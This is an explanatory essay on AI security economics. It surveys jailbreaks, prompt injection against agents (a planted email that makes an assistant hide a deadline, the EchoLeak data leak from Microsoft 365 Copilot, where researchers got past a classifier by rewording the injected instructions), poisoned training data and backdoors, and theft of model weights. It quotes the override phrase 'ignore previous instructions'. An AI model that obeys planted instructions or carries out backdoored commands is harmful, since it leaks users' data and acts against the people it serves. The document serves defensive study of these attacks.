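Anthropic tried to use such a buffer in April 2026. It gave companies including Apple, Google and Microsoft early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous for general release, so they could strengthen their defences (Fortune, 2026). Participants received $100 million in usage credits to find and patch flaws in their own systems and in important open-source software, according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. Two months later, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with safeguards against hacking.

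The buffer ends for good when someone releases an open-weight model with the same ability, because nobody can recall the copies. Once one person has removed the refusals and published the altered model, everyone else pays only for computer time. AISI reports early evidence that developers can keep a model from learning some harmful abilities by leaving certain material out of its training data. This safeguard would remain after the weights are released, but it is unclear how precisely it can target an ability or how well it works.

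### AI systems as labour

AI systems can also find attacks, which lowers the fixed cost. If a program cut the expert's time in the invented example from seven hours to 42 minutes, a single use would cost $70.50 instead of $700.50, ignoring the cost of running the program. The average cost per use over a thousand uses would fall only from $1.20 to $0.57. Automation therefore makes the most difference to an attacker who works alone and needs the jailbreak once or twice, because he can't spread the cost of the expert's time over many uses as a gang that shares its jailbreaks can.

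Defenders can use the same labour. Anthropic says, for example, that the government of Alberta has used Claude since 2025 to find and fix vulnerabilities in its systems. Defenders may also get better tools than attackers. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5 but has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gives it only to selected organisations for defensive work. This advantage lasts only as long as the adaptation buffer. Defenders who find a flaw must also repair it on every machine before an attacker exploits it on any of them.

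### Whether a jailbroken model is still useful

In earlier research, elaborate jailbreaks seemed to make models less capable, an effect researchers call the jailbreak tax. This gave defenders another reason for hope, since an attacker would gain little if the jailbroken model gave bad answers.

In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this at Anthropic with 28 jailbreaks on five sets of multiple-choice science questions, mostly in biology. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model tested, lost an average of 33.1 percent of its accuracy. Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest, lost 7.7 percent when it was allowed to reason at length. Opus lost only 2 percent under the AISI attack.

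Most attackers do not have the AISI attack, and the jailbreaks they can use still reduce the model's ability somewhat. Most of these jailbreaks rarely got past Anthropic's latest classifier. Those that hid the request in a complex cipher got past it in 52 to 92 percent of cases, but the model lost about a third of its ability. One jailbreak evaded the classifier 84 percent of the time on two of the three models that have this protection, with a loss of only 10 to 14 percent.

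The losses were also larger on questions that required more reasoning. In a preliminary test in which a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training worked as an agent, jailbreaks lowered its performance by an average of 40 percent. If that means 40 percent fewer successes, the attacker needs about 1.7 times as many attempts for each success (1/0.6), which is a small increase when attempts are cheap. Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to rely on this loss of performance when they argue that a model is safe.

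The extra attempts help only an attacker who can tell when an attempt has failed. A hacker finds out quickly whether his code runs, but a novice using a faulty laboratory procedure may lose weeks before discovering the mistake.

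## Prompt injection and the hijacking of AI agents

In prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in an email, a web page or a file, and someone else's AI agent reads them. The attacker may never use the model himself, whereas a jailbreaker has to ask the model for what he wants.

### An assistant reads the wrong email

A man asks his assistant, an agent with access to his inbox, whether he has any urgent email. The agent fetches the new messages, and the software adds them to the model's input. One is about a contract deadline. Another looks like marketing but contains an instruction to mark the deadline message as read and leave it out of the summary. The model does both, and the man misses the deadline because the summary leaves it out.

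*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public contest, held on a platform run by the security company Gray Swan, that used a simulated inbox. Indirect prompt injection works because the model receives the user's request and the attacker's instruction as parts of the same text.

SQL injection is a similar problem in databases. An attacker types a database command into a field on a web page, such as the one for a surname, and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the surname separately, so that the database never treats the surname as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, David C, a technical director there, points out that a language model offers no such separation, because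 it only predicts the next token from the text so far. Developers can label outside text as data, or train the model to give that text less authority, but the model may still follow it. They can also block phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", but an attacker can reword them in endless ways.

David C prefers to compare the model to a "confused deputy", a computer security term for a program that an attacker tricks into misusing its authority. The programmer Norm Hardy popularized the term in 1988 with a story about a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run. The compiler had permission to write to the directory that held the company's billing file. Users could choose where it saved its debugging output, and when one of them gave the name of the billing file, the compiler overwrote the bills using its own permission, which the user lacked. Likewise,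 the sender of the marketing email has no access to the man's inbox but can exploit the assistant's access.

A programmer can fix the compiler by making it use the customer's permissions whenever it writes to a file the customer named. This works because the compiler can tell which file names came from the customer. A language model does not reliably track who asked for what, so David C calls it an "inherently confusable deputy".

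### Who pays and who gets hurt

A jailbreaker pays for his own queries, risks his own account and mostly endangers other people. In prompt injection, the user is usually the victim, and he or his employer also pays for the computation that carries out the attack. The attacker pays only to send an email, and he does not need an account that the company running the model could close. In the earlier formula, the cost of a try and the expected penalty are both close to zero, so an attack can be profitable even if it rarely works.

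The attacker is at a disadvantage because he usually can't see what the agent did with his message. He can practise on his own copy of the product, but he may not know which tools the victim's agent has or what else is in the inbox. David C expects attackers to need several tries, and recommends that companies watch for failed tool calls as an early sign of an attack.

In June 2025, researchers at the company Aim Security published a demonstration of a flaw they called EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions using their company's emails and documents. An attacker could send an employee an ordinary-looking email containing instructions for Copilot, and the employee did not need to open it. If the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot could retrieve the email along with confidential files, follow the instructions, and put confidential information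 into a web address in its answer. The employee's software then loaded that address automatically, which sent the information to the attacker. Microsoft had a classifier to catch injected instructions, but the researchers got past it by wording theirs as if for a human reader. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said that it had affected no customers.

### Success over repeated attempts

If each try succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *k* tries succeeds is

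1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

An attacker who makes *k* independent tries, each with probability *p* of success, succeeds at least once with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. If each try has a 1 percent chance of success, the attacker's chance is 9.6 percent after 10 tries and 63.4 percent after 100. Anthropic has reported a 1 percent success rate in a test against an adaptive attacker, and PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes that figure as a meaningful risk and not a solved problem.

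Real tries are not independent. A 1 percent success rate could mean that every message has a 1 percent chance of working, or that one message in a hundred always works and the rest never do. In the second case, an attacker who finds a message that works can send it to everyone who uses the same agent. Targets also differ. Suppose half of all agents can never be hijacked and the other half are hijacked on 2 percent of tries. The average is still 1 percent, but an attacker who makes 100 tries against an agent picked at random has only a 43 percent chance of success, because half the time no try can work.

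Published results show the effect of such differences. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a Gray Swan test of Opus 4.5 at three different numbers of attempts. VentureBeat gives figures for Claude Opus 4.6 operating a computer through its screen, with its extra safeguards switched off. The figures for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 come from Anthropic's Opus 5 system card, as quoted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). The last column shows the formula's prediction based on the single-attempt success rate.

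| Model | Source | One try | Tries | Measured | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | The Decoder | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | The Decoder | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | VentureBeat | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | over 99.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Schneier on Security | 0.5% | 15 | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Schneier on Security | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3.0% |

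The tests differ, so readers can't use the table to rank all the models. But in every row the formula overestimates the attacker's success, and for Opus 4.5 the gap grows with the number of tries. Attacks succeed early in some scenarios and keep failing in others, so a buyer who knows only the single-try rate can't work out the risk from a patient attacker and should ask for the measured figures.

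Success also depends on the setting. In a restricted coding environment, the attack on Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 tries. When the attack came through the screen, the safeguards lowered its success rate after 200 tries from 78.6 to 57.1 percent.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that attacks on Astra succeeded within 15 tries 8.5 percent of the time, based on 1,810 attacks collected from Gray Swan's contests. The rate for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, was 27.0 percent. Astra looks about four times as easy to hijack as Opus 5, but Anthropic's system card puts Sol's rate at 20.0 percent within 15 tries, so the companies probably used different attacks or settings. Both companies report large improvements over their own earlier models.

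In OpenAI's internal test, 3.77 percent of single attacks succeeded against Sol and 0.21 percent against Astra, an 18-fold drop. However, the attacks came from GPT-Red, an automated attacker, and OpenAI had trained Astra against attackers of the same kind.

OpenAI also tested how agents respond to planted messages like those that agents exchanged before the attack on Hugging Face. It showed an agent a simulated message board with posts urging it to disclose private information or approve illicit access. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke agents into following these instructions. Sol followed them 52 percent of the time, and Astra never did.

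The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 scenarios where it used a web browser. These scenarios are not a random sample of the situations an agent meets, and even if they were, the calculation used for FAR.AI's fruitless searches would allow a true success rate for attacks of up to 2.3 percent. Google DeepMind's teams of attacking agents hijacked even the most resistant model they tried in a third of scenarios.

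### Two public contests

The largest body of evidence comes from a contest that Gray Swan held from 8 March to 6 April 2025, with sponsorship from AISI and several leading AI companies. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that participants attacked agents built on 22 models in 44 simulated jobs. In one, they had to make an agent working as a medical clerk reveal another patient's records. AI judges assessed each submission first, and participants could appeal to human experts.

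Nearly 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 62,000 (roughly one in 29) succeeded. Every model failed repeatedly. The prizes totalled $171,800, or less than $3 per success. That figure leaves out the participants' time, so it isn't the full cost of an attack, but it shows how cheaply an organiser can buy successful attacks in bulk.

The contest's definition of "prompt injection" also covered direct attacks, in which the user tries to talk the agent out of its rules, though these are closer to jailbreaks. Direct attacks succeeded in 5.7 percent of sessions, while attacks planted in outside material succeeded in 27.1 percent. The gap was widest when the goal was a forbidden action, at 4.2 against 36.8 percent. The gap may arise because refusal training mostly teaches models to judge users' requests and gives them less practice at distrusting documents.

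The organisers then selected 4,700 of the successful attacks and replayed them against 19 models, two of which, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, were not in the contest. A single attack made the models break their rules in 20 to 60 percent of the jobs. With ten attacks, most models broke them in nearly all of the jobs. Attacks that worked on the more resistant models also tended to work on weaker ones. An attacker with such a collection therefore avoids most of the work of finding an attack, even against a new model.

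More capable models were slightly harder to hijack. AISI compared how well models resisted attacks from the contest with their scores on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and found an R² of 0.097, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.31. Differences in capability therefore account for less than 10 percent of the differences in resistance.

The result is uncertain because it comes from few models. If AISI compared the 19 models from the replay test, a correlation of 0.31 could easily arise by chance, but the data would also be consistent with a true correlation as high as about 0.67. The data show that a capable model can be easy to hijack, but not whether more capable models are harder to hijack on average. Anthropic and OpenAI have since reported improvements, which fit AISI's view that a developer's investment in safeguards matters more than capability.

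In the later contest, which included the inbox example, an attack counted only if the agent also hid it from the user. Dziemian and colleagues report 271,588 attempts by 464 participants on 13 models, with 8,648 successes. The success rate ranged from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 (about 200 attempts per success) to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro (about 12). Successes rose steadily with attempts throughout, so the participants as a group did not run out of ideas. Participants knew more than most real attackers would, including the whole conversation so far and the exact action they had to cause. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, though an attacker who could send several messages might do better.

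Gray Swan has held the contest five more times, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) by the developer Reflection. Another event will pay for attacks on finished commercial agents. Its results will better reflect what an attacker faces, because finished products include monitoring and permissions that a test of the model alone leaves out.

### Whether anyone can cure it

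David C thinks there is a good chance nobody will ever fix prompt injection as completely as programmers can fix SQL injection. He advises companies to distrust any product advertised as stopping it, and not to use a language model if they cannot tolerate the remaining risk. The Decoder reports that OpenAI also conceded in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved. Opus 5's low rates do not refute either view, for the reason Herley gave.

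David C is pessimistic about the model, but he recommends designing the surrounding software on the assumption that an attacker will sometimes control the model's output. He refers to CaMeL, a design that Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025.

Suppose a user asks an agent to send this month's invoice to the accountant whose address is in Dana's last email. With CaMeL, one model receives the user's request and a list of tools, but none of the emails. It writes a short program that finds Dana's email, extracts the address, finds the invoice and sends it. A second model reads Dana's email and returns the address, but cannot use any tools. Ordinary software runs the program and records where each piece of information came from.

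Suppose an attacker has planted text in the email. An instruction to delete the inbox would have no effect, because the program has no step for deleting anything and the model that wrote the program never receives the email. More carefully written text might cause the second model to return the attacker's address instead of the accountant's. The software still records that the address came from an email, and a rule can block invoices to such addresses unless the user approves. PYMNTS also mentions Microsoft's FIDES, another design that controls how information flows through an agent.

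This protection makes the agent less useful. On a standard set of agent tasks, an agent with CaMeL completed 77 percent, compared with 84 percent for an unprotected one, and used nearly three times as many tokens. Someone also has to write the rules, and if these are strict, the software will keep asking permission from the user, who may start approving everything without reading it. An agent with CaMeL, like others that plan before they read, also does badly at jobs such as fixing a program, where each error message determines the next step.

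David C also likes a simpler rule from a social media discussion, that a model should have only the privileges of whoever wrote the text it is reading. An assistant reading a stranger's email could then do only what the stranger could do. According to The Record, the author of a solution David C highlighted admitted it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

### Removing an outcome

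On the attacker-resources view, a defence makes attacks more expensive, but CaMeL seems to make one kind of attack impossible. If no text in an email can make the software send an invoice to an unapproved address, then *p*, the chance that a single email causes that outcome, is zero. The chance that at least one of *k* emails succeeds, 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ, is then also zero, however many the attacker can afford to send. For this one route, the premise that anyone with enough resources can break any practical system is false.

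An attacker could still break into the mailbox of an approved contact, find a bug in the software that enforces the rules, or word a message so that the user approves the payment himself. Each of these takes resources that some attackers will have. The security of the whole product can therefore still be measured by the attacker's resources, but the attacker can no longer rely on thousands of tries that take almost no resources. That may be enough to stop someone whose only skill is writing persuasive emails. But few people have yet attacked such designs with the persistence that broke the defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*.

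The guarantee also covers an agent's actions but not what it tells people, which is much of its work. In the inbox example, the software could stop the agent from marking the deadline message as read because of the planted text, but it could not ensure that the summary mentioned the deadline. To summarise the emails, a model has to read them, including the one that contains the planted text.

In David C's example of prompt injection, a recruiter uses a tool that scores CVs, and a candidate hides text in his CV telling the model to approve it. The recruiter can build the tool so that it never emails anyone or opens other candidates' files, but the score has to depend on what the CV contains, so only the model's resistance to the hidden instruction protects the score. If 200 applicants did this, each with an independent 1 percent chance of success, there would be an 87 percent chance that at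 least one got an interview this way.

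## Poisoned training data and backdoors

An attacker who poisons training data gets a model trained on his text, whereas in prompt injection the text enters the model's input while it is doing a task for a user. The effect of poisoning is stored in the model's weights, so every copy of the model has it.

### How a few examples shape a model

Each training example shifts the model's weights slightly, making the output it contains more likely. Suppose an attacker adds documents in which nonsense follows a strange word found nowhere else in the data. Each of these documents makes the model more likely to write nonsense after that word. These small shifts add up because ordinary documents don't contain the word and so hardly counteract them. The result is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Ordinary tests miss it because they don't include the trigger.

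Bad data without a trigger competes with good data over the same inputs, so its share of the whole matters. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained language models on partly corrupted text and measured their perplexity on clean text, which is higher the worse a model predicts the next token. The damage roughly followed

*Δ* = *C* × *ε*ᵃ

where *Δ* is the relative increase in perplexity over a matching clean model, *ε* is the corrupted share of the data, and *C* and *a* depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. If *C* and *a* stay the same, doing equal damage to a model with ten times as much training data takes ten times as much bad text. The developer can also notice this damage, because it lowers the model's general quality.

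### The 250-document result

Earlier studies of backdoors usually assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1 percent. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint study by Anthropic, AISI and Britain's Alan Turing Institute. They trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights, using about 20 tokens of text per weight, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the data. They also tried half and double the usual amount of clean text for the two smaller sizes. They trained 72 models in all.

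The researchers planted a harmless backdoor, meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Researchers can measure this behaviour without further training. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size tested.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. The largest model trained on 260 billion tokens, which makes the poisoned share

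420,000 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016 percent

The same documents made up 0.0035 percent of the smallest model's training data, about 20 times their share of the largest model's. If the attacker had needed to poison 0.1 percent of the training data, the largest model would have required about 155,000 documents.

The number of poisoned documents needed is nearly, but not exactly, constant across model sizes. Anthropic's charts show that 250 documents affected the smallest model later in training than the larger ones, and about half as strongly. With 500 documents, the effects on models of different sizes were hard to tell apart.

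Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they resumed training an existing model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They also fine-tuned a model to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. The pattern therefore held for one harmful behaviour, but in fine-tuning, where outsiders have a harder time reaching the data. The study did not show that harmful behaviours follow the pattern in pre-training, that the pattern holds for models far larger than 13 billion weights, or that the backdoors would survive safety training.

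### Harmful actions and later training

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested two of those gaps together. They poisoned only the pre-training data, then used clean data to turn each model into an agent that runs commands on a computer. The planted behaviour was to download and run a program from the attacker's server. One trigger was a rare string of characters, which an attacker would have to put somewhere the agent would read it. The other was a file path containing a company's name, which an employee of that company might type without the attacker doing anything.

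With 0.1 percent of the data poisoned, the finished agents produced the attacker's command on these shares of prompts:

| Weights | File path | Rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

A prompt counted as a success if any of 32 tries produced the command, so the success rate for a single try is lower. The agents almost never produced the command without the trigger, and they did about as well as clean models on tests of ability.

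A backdoor can therefore survive clean training and cause a harmful action. But that took 100 million tokens of poison, or roughly 500,000 documents, which was 0.1 percent of this data. When Hu and colleagues used only 2,500 documents, with the rare string as trigger, the largest model produced the command on 1.4 percent of prompts. Those documents together held slightly more text than the 250 in the earlier study but had a far weaker effect. The 1.4 percent comes from a single training run, and a run with 20 times as much poison reached only 0.8 percent, so chance played a large part. Nobody knows how few documents the file-path trigger needs, because Hu and colleagues tested it only with the full 0.1 percent.

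Their experiment also can't show whether the number of poisoned examples matters or their share of the data, since every model trained on the same 100 billion tokens. *SilentCall* (2026) tests the two separately in fine-tuning. In 161 runs on a model with 4 billion weights, the model never learned a backdoor in an agent's use of tools from fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when these made up 49 percent of the data. Backdoors became common from about 1,000 examples. Success therefore depended on the number of examples rather than their share, though different behaviours evidently need different numbers. Model size may matter as well. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), which poisoned small sets of add-on weights, a model with 7 billion weights needed fewer examples than one with 1.5 billion.

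Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, found that larger models lost more of the poison in later training, whereas those of Hu and colleagues kept more. They planted claims that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, with no trigger. At a dose of 0.1 percent, the claims moved the preferences of their largest model, with 1.3 billion weights, by 19.0 percentage points, but only 2.6 points remained after clean instruction training. Their smallest model kept 7.4 of its 18.6 points. The missing trigger may explain the difference from Hu and colleagues' result, because ordinary training can correct a general preference but rarely changes the response to a trigger that never appears in the training data. An attacker therefore can't tell from a model's size whether the planted behaviour will survive.

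### Getting the documents into the data

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) estimated in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that an attacker could have bought enough control to tamper with 0.01 percent of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two collections of links to captioned images, for $60. For LAION-400M, that is 40,000 images at about 0.15 cents each. For $1,000, an attacker could have controlled between 0.02 and 0.79 percent of each of ten image datasets. Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack of this kind.

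The researchers warned the maintainers, and six of the ten datasets adopted integrity checks, which compare each downloaded file with a digital fingerprint of the original. The $60 figure is therefore partly out of date, and the fix was inexpensive. The checks don't detect material that was already poisoned when the maintainer took the fingerprint.

For text, Graf and colleagues estimated how often something posted in a website's comments would end up in a language model's training data. Of the pages they sampled, 3.4 percent had comments. About 71.9 percent of planted comments survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5 percent of those passed the filters that developers use to remove poor text:

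0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

At that rate, getting 250 documents into the data takes about 190,000 attempts, and getting 500,000 in takes about 380 million. An attacker would need fewer attempts by skipping pages that have no comments. But Graf and colleagues simulated the posting, so their estimate may miss defences that would stop an automated poster on a live site. They also used one published set of filters, and leading companies may use stricter ones. Their comments averaged under 40 words, far shorter than the documents in the 250-document study, so 250 comments might not be enough.

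### What happens to the attacker's price

Suppose *N* documents have to reach the data, each attempt costs *k*, a share *q* of attempts gets through, and the behaviour survives later training with probability *s*. The expected cost of a working backdoor is then

(*N* × *k*) / (*q* × *s*)

With 250 documents, one cent per attempt and *q* = 0.0013, the attacker spends about $1,900 per campaign. If one campaign in ten survives, a working backdoor costs about $19,000. The cost per attempt and the survival rate are invented.

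If *N* does stay constant, a developer who trains on 100 times as much data gains no protection from the extra text but has 100 times as much to check. Lengthening a cipher's key, by contrast, adds far more work for the attacker than for the defender. The defender can still raise the price of an attack by changing *q*. A new filter that stopped 99 percent of the poison that now gets through would multiply that price by 100, whatever the size of the model.

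The formula also overstates the attacker's chances, because it assumes that he can keep trying. A jailbreaker sees the result of each attempt in seconds, but a poisoner has to wait for someone to collect the data, train a model and release it. If the trigger then does nothing, he may not know whether a filter removed his documents or later training removed the behaviour. He can test the attack on small models of his own, but the conflicting results on whether backdoors survive make such tests a poor guide. Anthropic considers poisoning "somewhat defense-favored", because the attacker has to act before the defender inspects the data and the model. It also argues that attackers were already limited mainly by access to the data, because someone who could be sure of getting one web page included could make that page longer.

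### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that inspecting a model cannot always reveal a backdoor. In their example, a bank pays another company to train a model for approving loans. The company wants to secretly sell applicants a service that changes a few digits of an application so that the model approves it.

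In one version, the company adds a check for a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. The check looks in the least important digits of the application, such as the last digits of the loan amount, and reverses the model's answer if it finds a valid signature. A tester who can only submit applications would have to forge a signature to detect the backdoor, and cryptographers believe there is no efficient way to do that. The method works for any classifier, but the proof that the backdoor is undetectable does not cover a tester who can inspect the model itself.

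The second version works even against a tester who has the weights and the training data. The company runs the agreed training procedure on the agreed data, but secretly chooses the procedure's starting random numbers. To distinguish these from truly random ones, the tester would have to solve a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is too hard to solve in practice. The proof covers only some simple kinds of model, and nobody has extended it to the training of large language models.

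An "efficient" test is one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. A tester with unlimited time could find these backdoors. The attacker therefore has a work factor like a cipher's, which no defence for models has.

The theorem also assumes that the attacker trains the model. This assumption covers a dishonest supplier, a stranger who publishes a doctored model, or an employee who plants a hidden loyalty, but not someone who posts documents on the web. Goldwasser and colleagues thought that backdoors planted through poisoned data would probably be detectable.

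*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that if an attacker can only label examples, a defender with as many labelled examples can learn the rule that triggers any working backdoor. For the backdoor to work, the model has to learn that rule from the examples through ordinary training, and the defender can run the same training. A rule that is too hard for the defender to learn is therefore also too hard for the model. In experiments on four language models, the attacker's models learned a simple secret rule with 86 to 94 percent accuracy, and the defender's recovered it with 85 to 93 percent. With a rule taken from cryptography, both did no better than chance.

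The defender needs the weights and a representative set of triggers, though, and an owner who suspects nothing has no triggers. Kaneko's result is about working out the rule, not noticing that a backdoor exists. It also assumes that the poisoned examples resemble the inputs that will later set off the backdoor, and the most effective documents in the agent experiment did not. A rule as simple as a company's name in a file path would still be easy to learn from examples, so the hard part for the defender is getting them.

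### Trusted data and retraining

A developer who can't count on finding a backdoor can try to keep poisoned text out of the training data. Graf and colleagues suggest removing comments or filtering them separately, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post, and comparing copies of a page over time to see what strangers have added. All of these measures lower *q*. Developers of models for languages with little text online have the most reason to take them, because an attacker can more easily poison a large share of a small supply.

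None of this protects the bank, whose supplier is the attacker. The bank could demand a mathematical proof that the supplier ran the agreed procedure, and provide the random numbers itself. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that producing such a proof takes considerably more computation than the training. This approach also works only if there is an agreed procedure to check, and a bank that hires a supplier for its expertise may not have one.

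The other common suggestion is further training on clean data. This slowly weakened the backdoor that switched languages, but in the largest agents the file-path backdoor worked on 92.0 percent of prompts after the first stage of clean training and 92.7 percent after the last. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that their signature backdoor can be built to survive such training. Retraining from scratch on clean data would remove a backdoor planted through poisoned data, but the developer would pay for the whole training run twice and would need to know which data were clean.

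Hu and colleagues think checking an agent's actions before they run is the more practical defence. Whatever the trigger, the agent has to issue the attacker's command before it can do any damage, and software outside the model can block an unapproved download even if nobody has found the backdoor. This software would help little against a model that inserts subtle flaws into the code it writes. Hu and colleagues did not test whether poisoned pre-training data can cause that behaviour.

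## Theft of models and the grading of attackers by resources

An attacker who wants a model for himself can copy its behaviour by querying it, much as a customer would, or steal its weights, which requires access to the computers that hold them.

### Copying a model through queries

Lohn describes the basic method, model extraction, in which an attacker sends a model many inputs, records the outputs, and uses them to build a close imitation. The attacker can then study the imitation to plan other attacks on the original. With language models the usual method is distillation, in which a developer trains a weaker model on a stronger model's answers. Companies routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions, but most would object to a competitor distilling them.

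In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese developers of copying Claude through over 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and it says the developers went through resellers who replaced each account it closed. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying requests with those of other customers.

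The developers mostly wanted Claude's skill at reasoning, coding and using tools. DeepSeek, for example, prompted Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, which produced worked examples for training. When Anthropic released a model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

Anthropic says it identified the developers from internet addresses, request details and, in some cases, reports from other companies. It also says it traced the DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers. But Anthropic competes with all three developers and campaigns for limits on chip exports to China, a policy it argues these findings support. Its post includes no reply from the accused and none of the underlying logs, so outsiders cannot use it to check the attribution.

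The number of exchanges also does not show how much the copiers gained. If each exchange produced 2,000 tokens at $15 per million, it would cost 3 cents. All 16 million would then cost $480,000, and DeepSeek's share $4,500. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The exchanges would be very cheap by comparison, but a copier still has to train his own model, and nobody has published how much these three improved.

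Defenders have trouble stopping this because each request looks harmless. RAND recommends limiting how many queries a customer can make with one set of credentials. But 16 million exchanges over 24,000 accounts averages fewer than 700 per account, which a busy programmer might also reach. Anthropic instead looks for thousands of similar prompts from accounts that seem to work together.

### Stealing the weights

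A thief who takes the weights has the model itself and does not need to train an imitation. According to RAND, he then needs only the model's architecture and the computing power to run it. The architecture is the plan of how the weights fit together, and he may be able to work it out from the weights. RAND put the cost of the computing power at less than half a cent per thousand tokens.

The owner of a stolen model cannot undo the theft. The owner still has the original file, so may not notice the theft, and even if the owner recovers one copy, the thief may have made others. The safeguards that the owner operates around the model don't apply to the stolen copy, and the thief can train the model to stop refusing requests, as with an open-weight model.

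Someone who steals a very large model may still have trouble running it in secret. NTIA, a US government agency, notes in its work on open-weight models that large models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, which matters for legal measures such as takedown requests. This might hinder a criminal gang, but not a government with its own data centres.

RAND counted one, arguably two, irreversible leaks of models that were among the most capable of their time. The models came from Meta in 2023 and Mistral in 2024.

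The size of a model's weights helps the defender somewhat. The weights of leading models take up terabytes, and moving one terabyte over a gigabit-per-second connection takes about 2.2 hours. If hardware limits the connection to a megabit per second, the same transfer takes 93 days, which leaves much more time to detect and stop the theft. Some of RAND's experts thought such limits would be very useful and hardly affect legitimate work, while others thought they would be ineffective and seriously harm it.

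Training methods are hard to protect because an employee can explain a good idea in one conversation. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), a RAND report, points out that a stolen method can improve every model the thief builds afterwards. However, the thief needs chips, data and skilled staff to use the method, while stolen weights work immediately.

### Five classes of attacker

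*Securing AI Model Weights* is the fullest application of the attacker-resources view to AI. Its authors interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to attack, from exploiting unpatched software to armed break-in. Common Criteria evaluators award points to an attack, but RAND grades the attackers themselves. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint its five classes:

1. One person with limited professional experience in security works for several days and spends up to $1,000.
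2. One capable professional works for several weeks, spends up to $10,000 and already has some hacking infrastructure of his own.
3. Ten experienced professionals work for several months with up to $1 million and major infrastructure. This class includes well-known criminal groups and industrial spies.
4. A hundred people with skills in hacking, spying and physical operations work for a year with up to $10 million. A state gives them legal cover and lets them intercept communications. The leading states can each run more than 100 such operations a year.
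5. A thousand people, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, work for years with up to $1 billion and access that a state has built up over decades. Only the most capable states can do this, and only for a handful of top priorities.

RAND also puts insiders in class 3. An insider, such as a senior researcher, has much less money and expertise than a criminal syndicate but already has access that the syndicate would have to work for. RAND groups the two because defending against either takes a similar investment, although the measures only partly overlap. An insider's place on the scale therefore depends on access, and the figures for people, time and budget do not apply to insiders.

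Each class has a matching security level. A system at level 3, for instance, can probably stop attackers in class 3. RAND makes a weaker claim for level 5, where a system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" class 5 operations.

To set the levels, experts scored how feasible each attack would be for each class of attacker, assuming the target was an average technology company with basic security. RAND then generally placed each countermeasure at the lowest level where the matching attackers could carry out the attack it counters. Eight of the attacks were probably infeasible for classes 1 to 3 but feasible for class 4 or 5, so a company worried only about criminals can ignore them.

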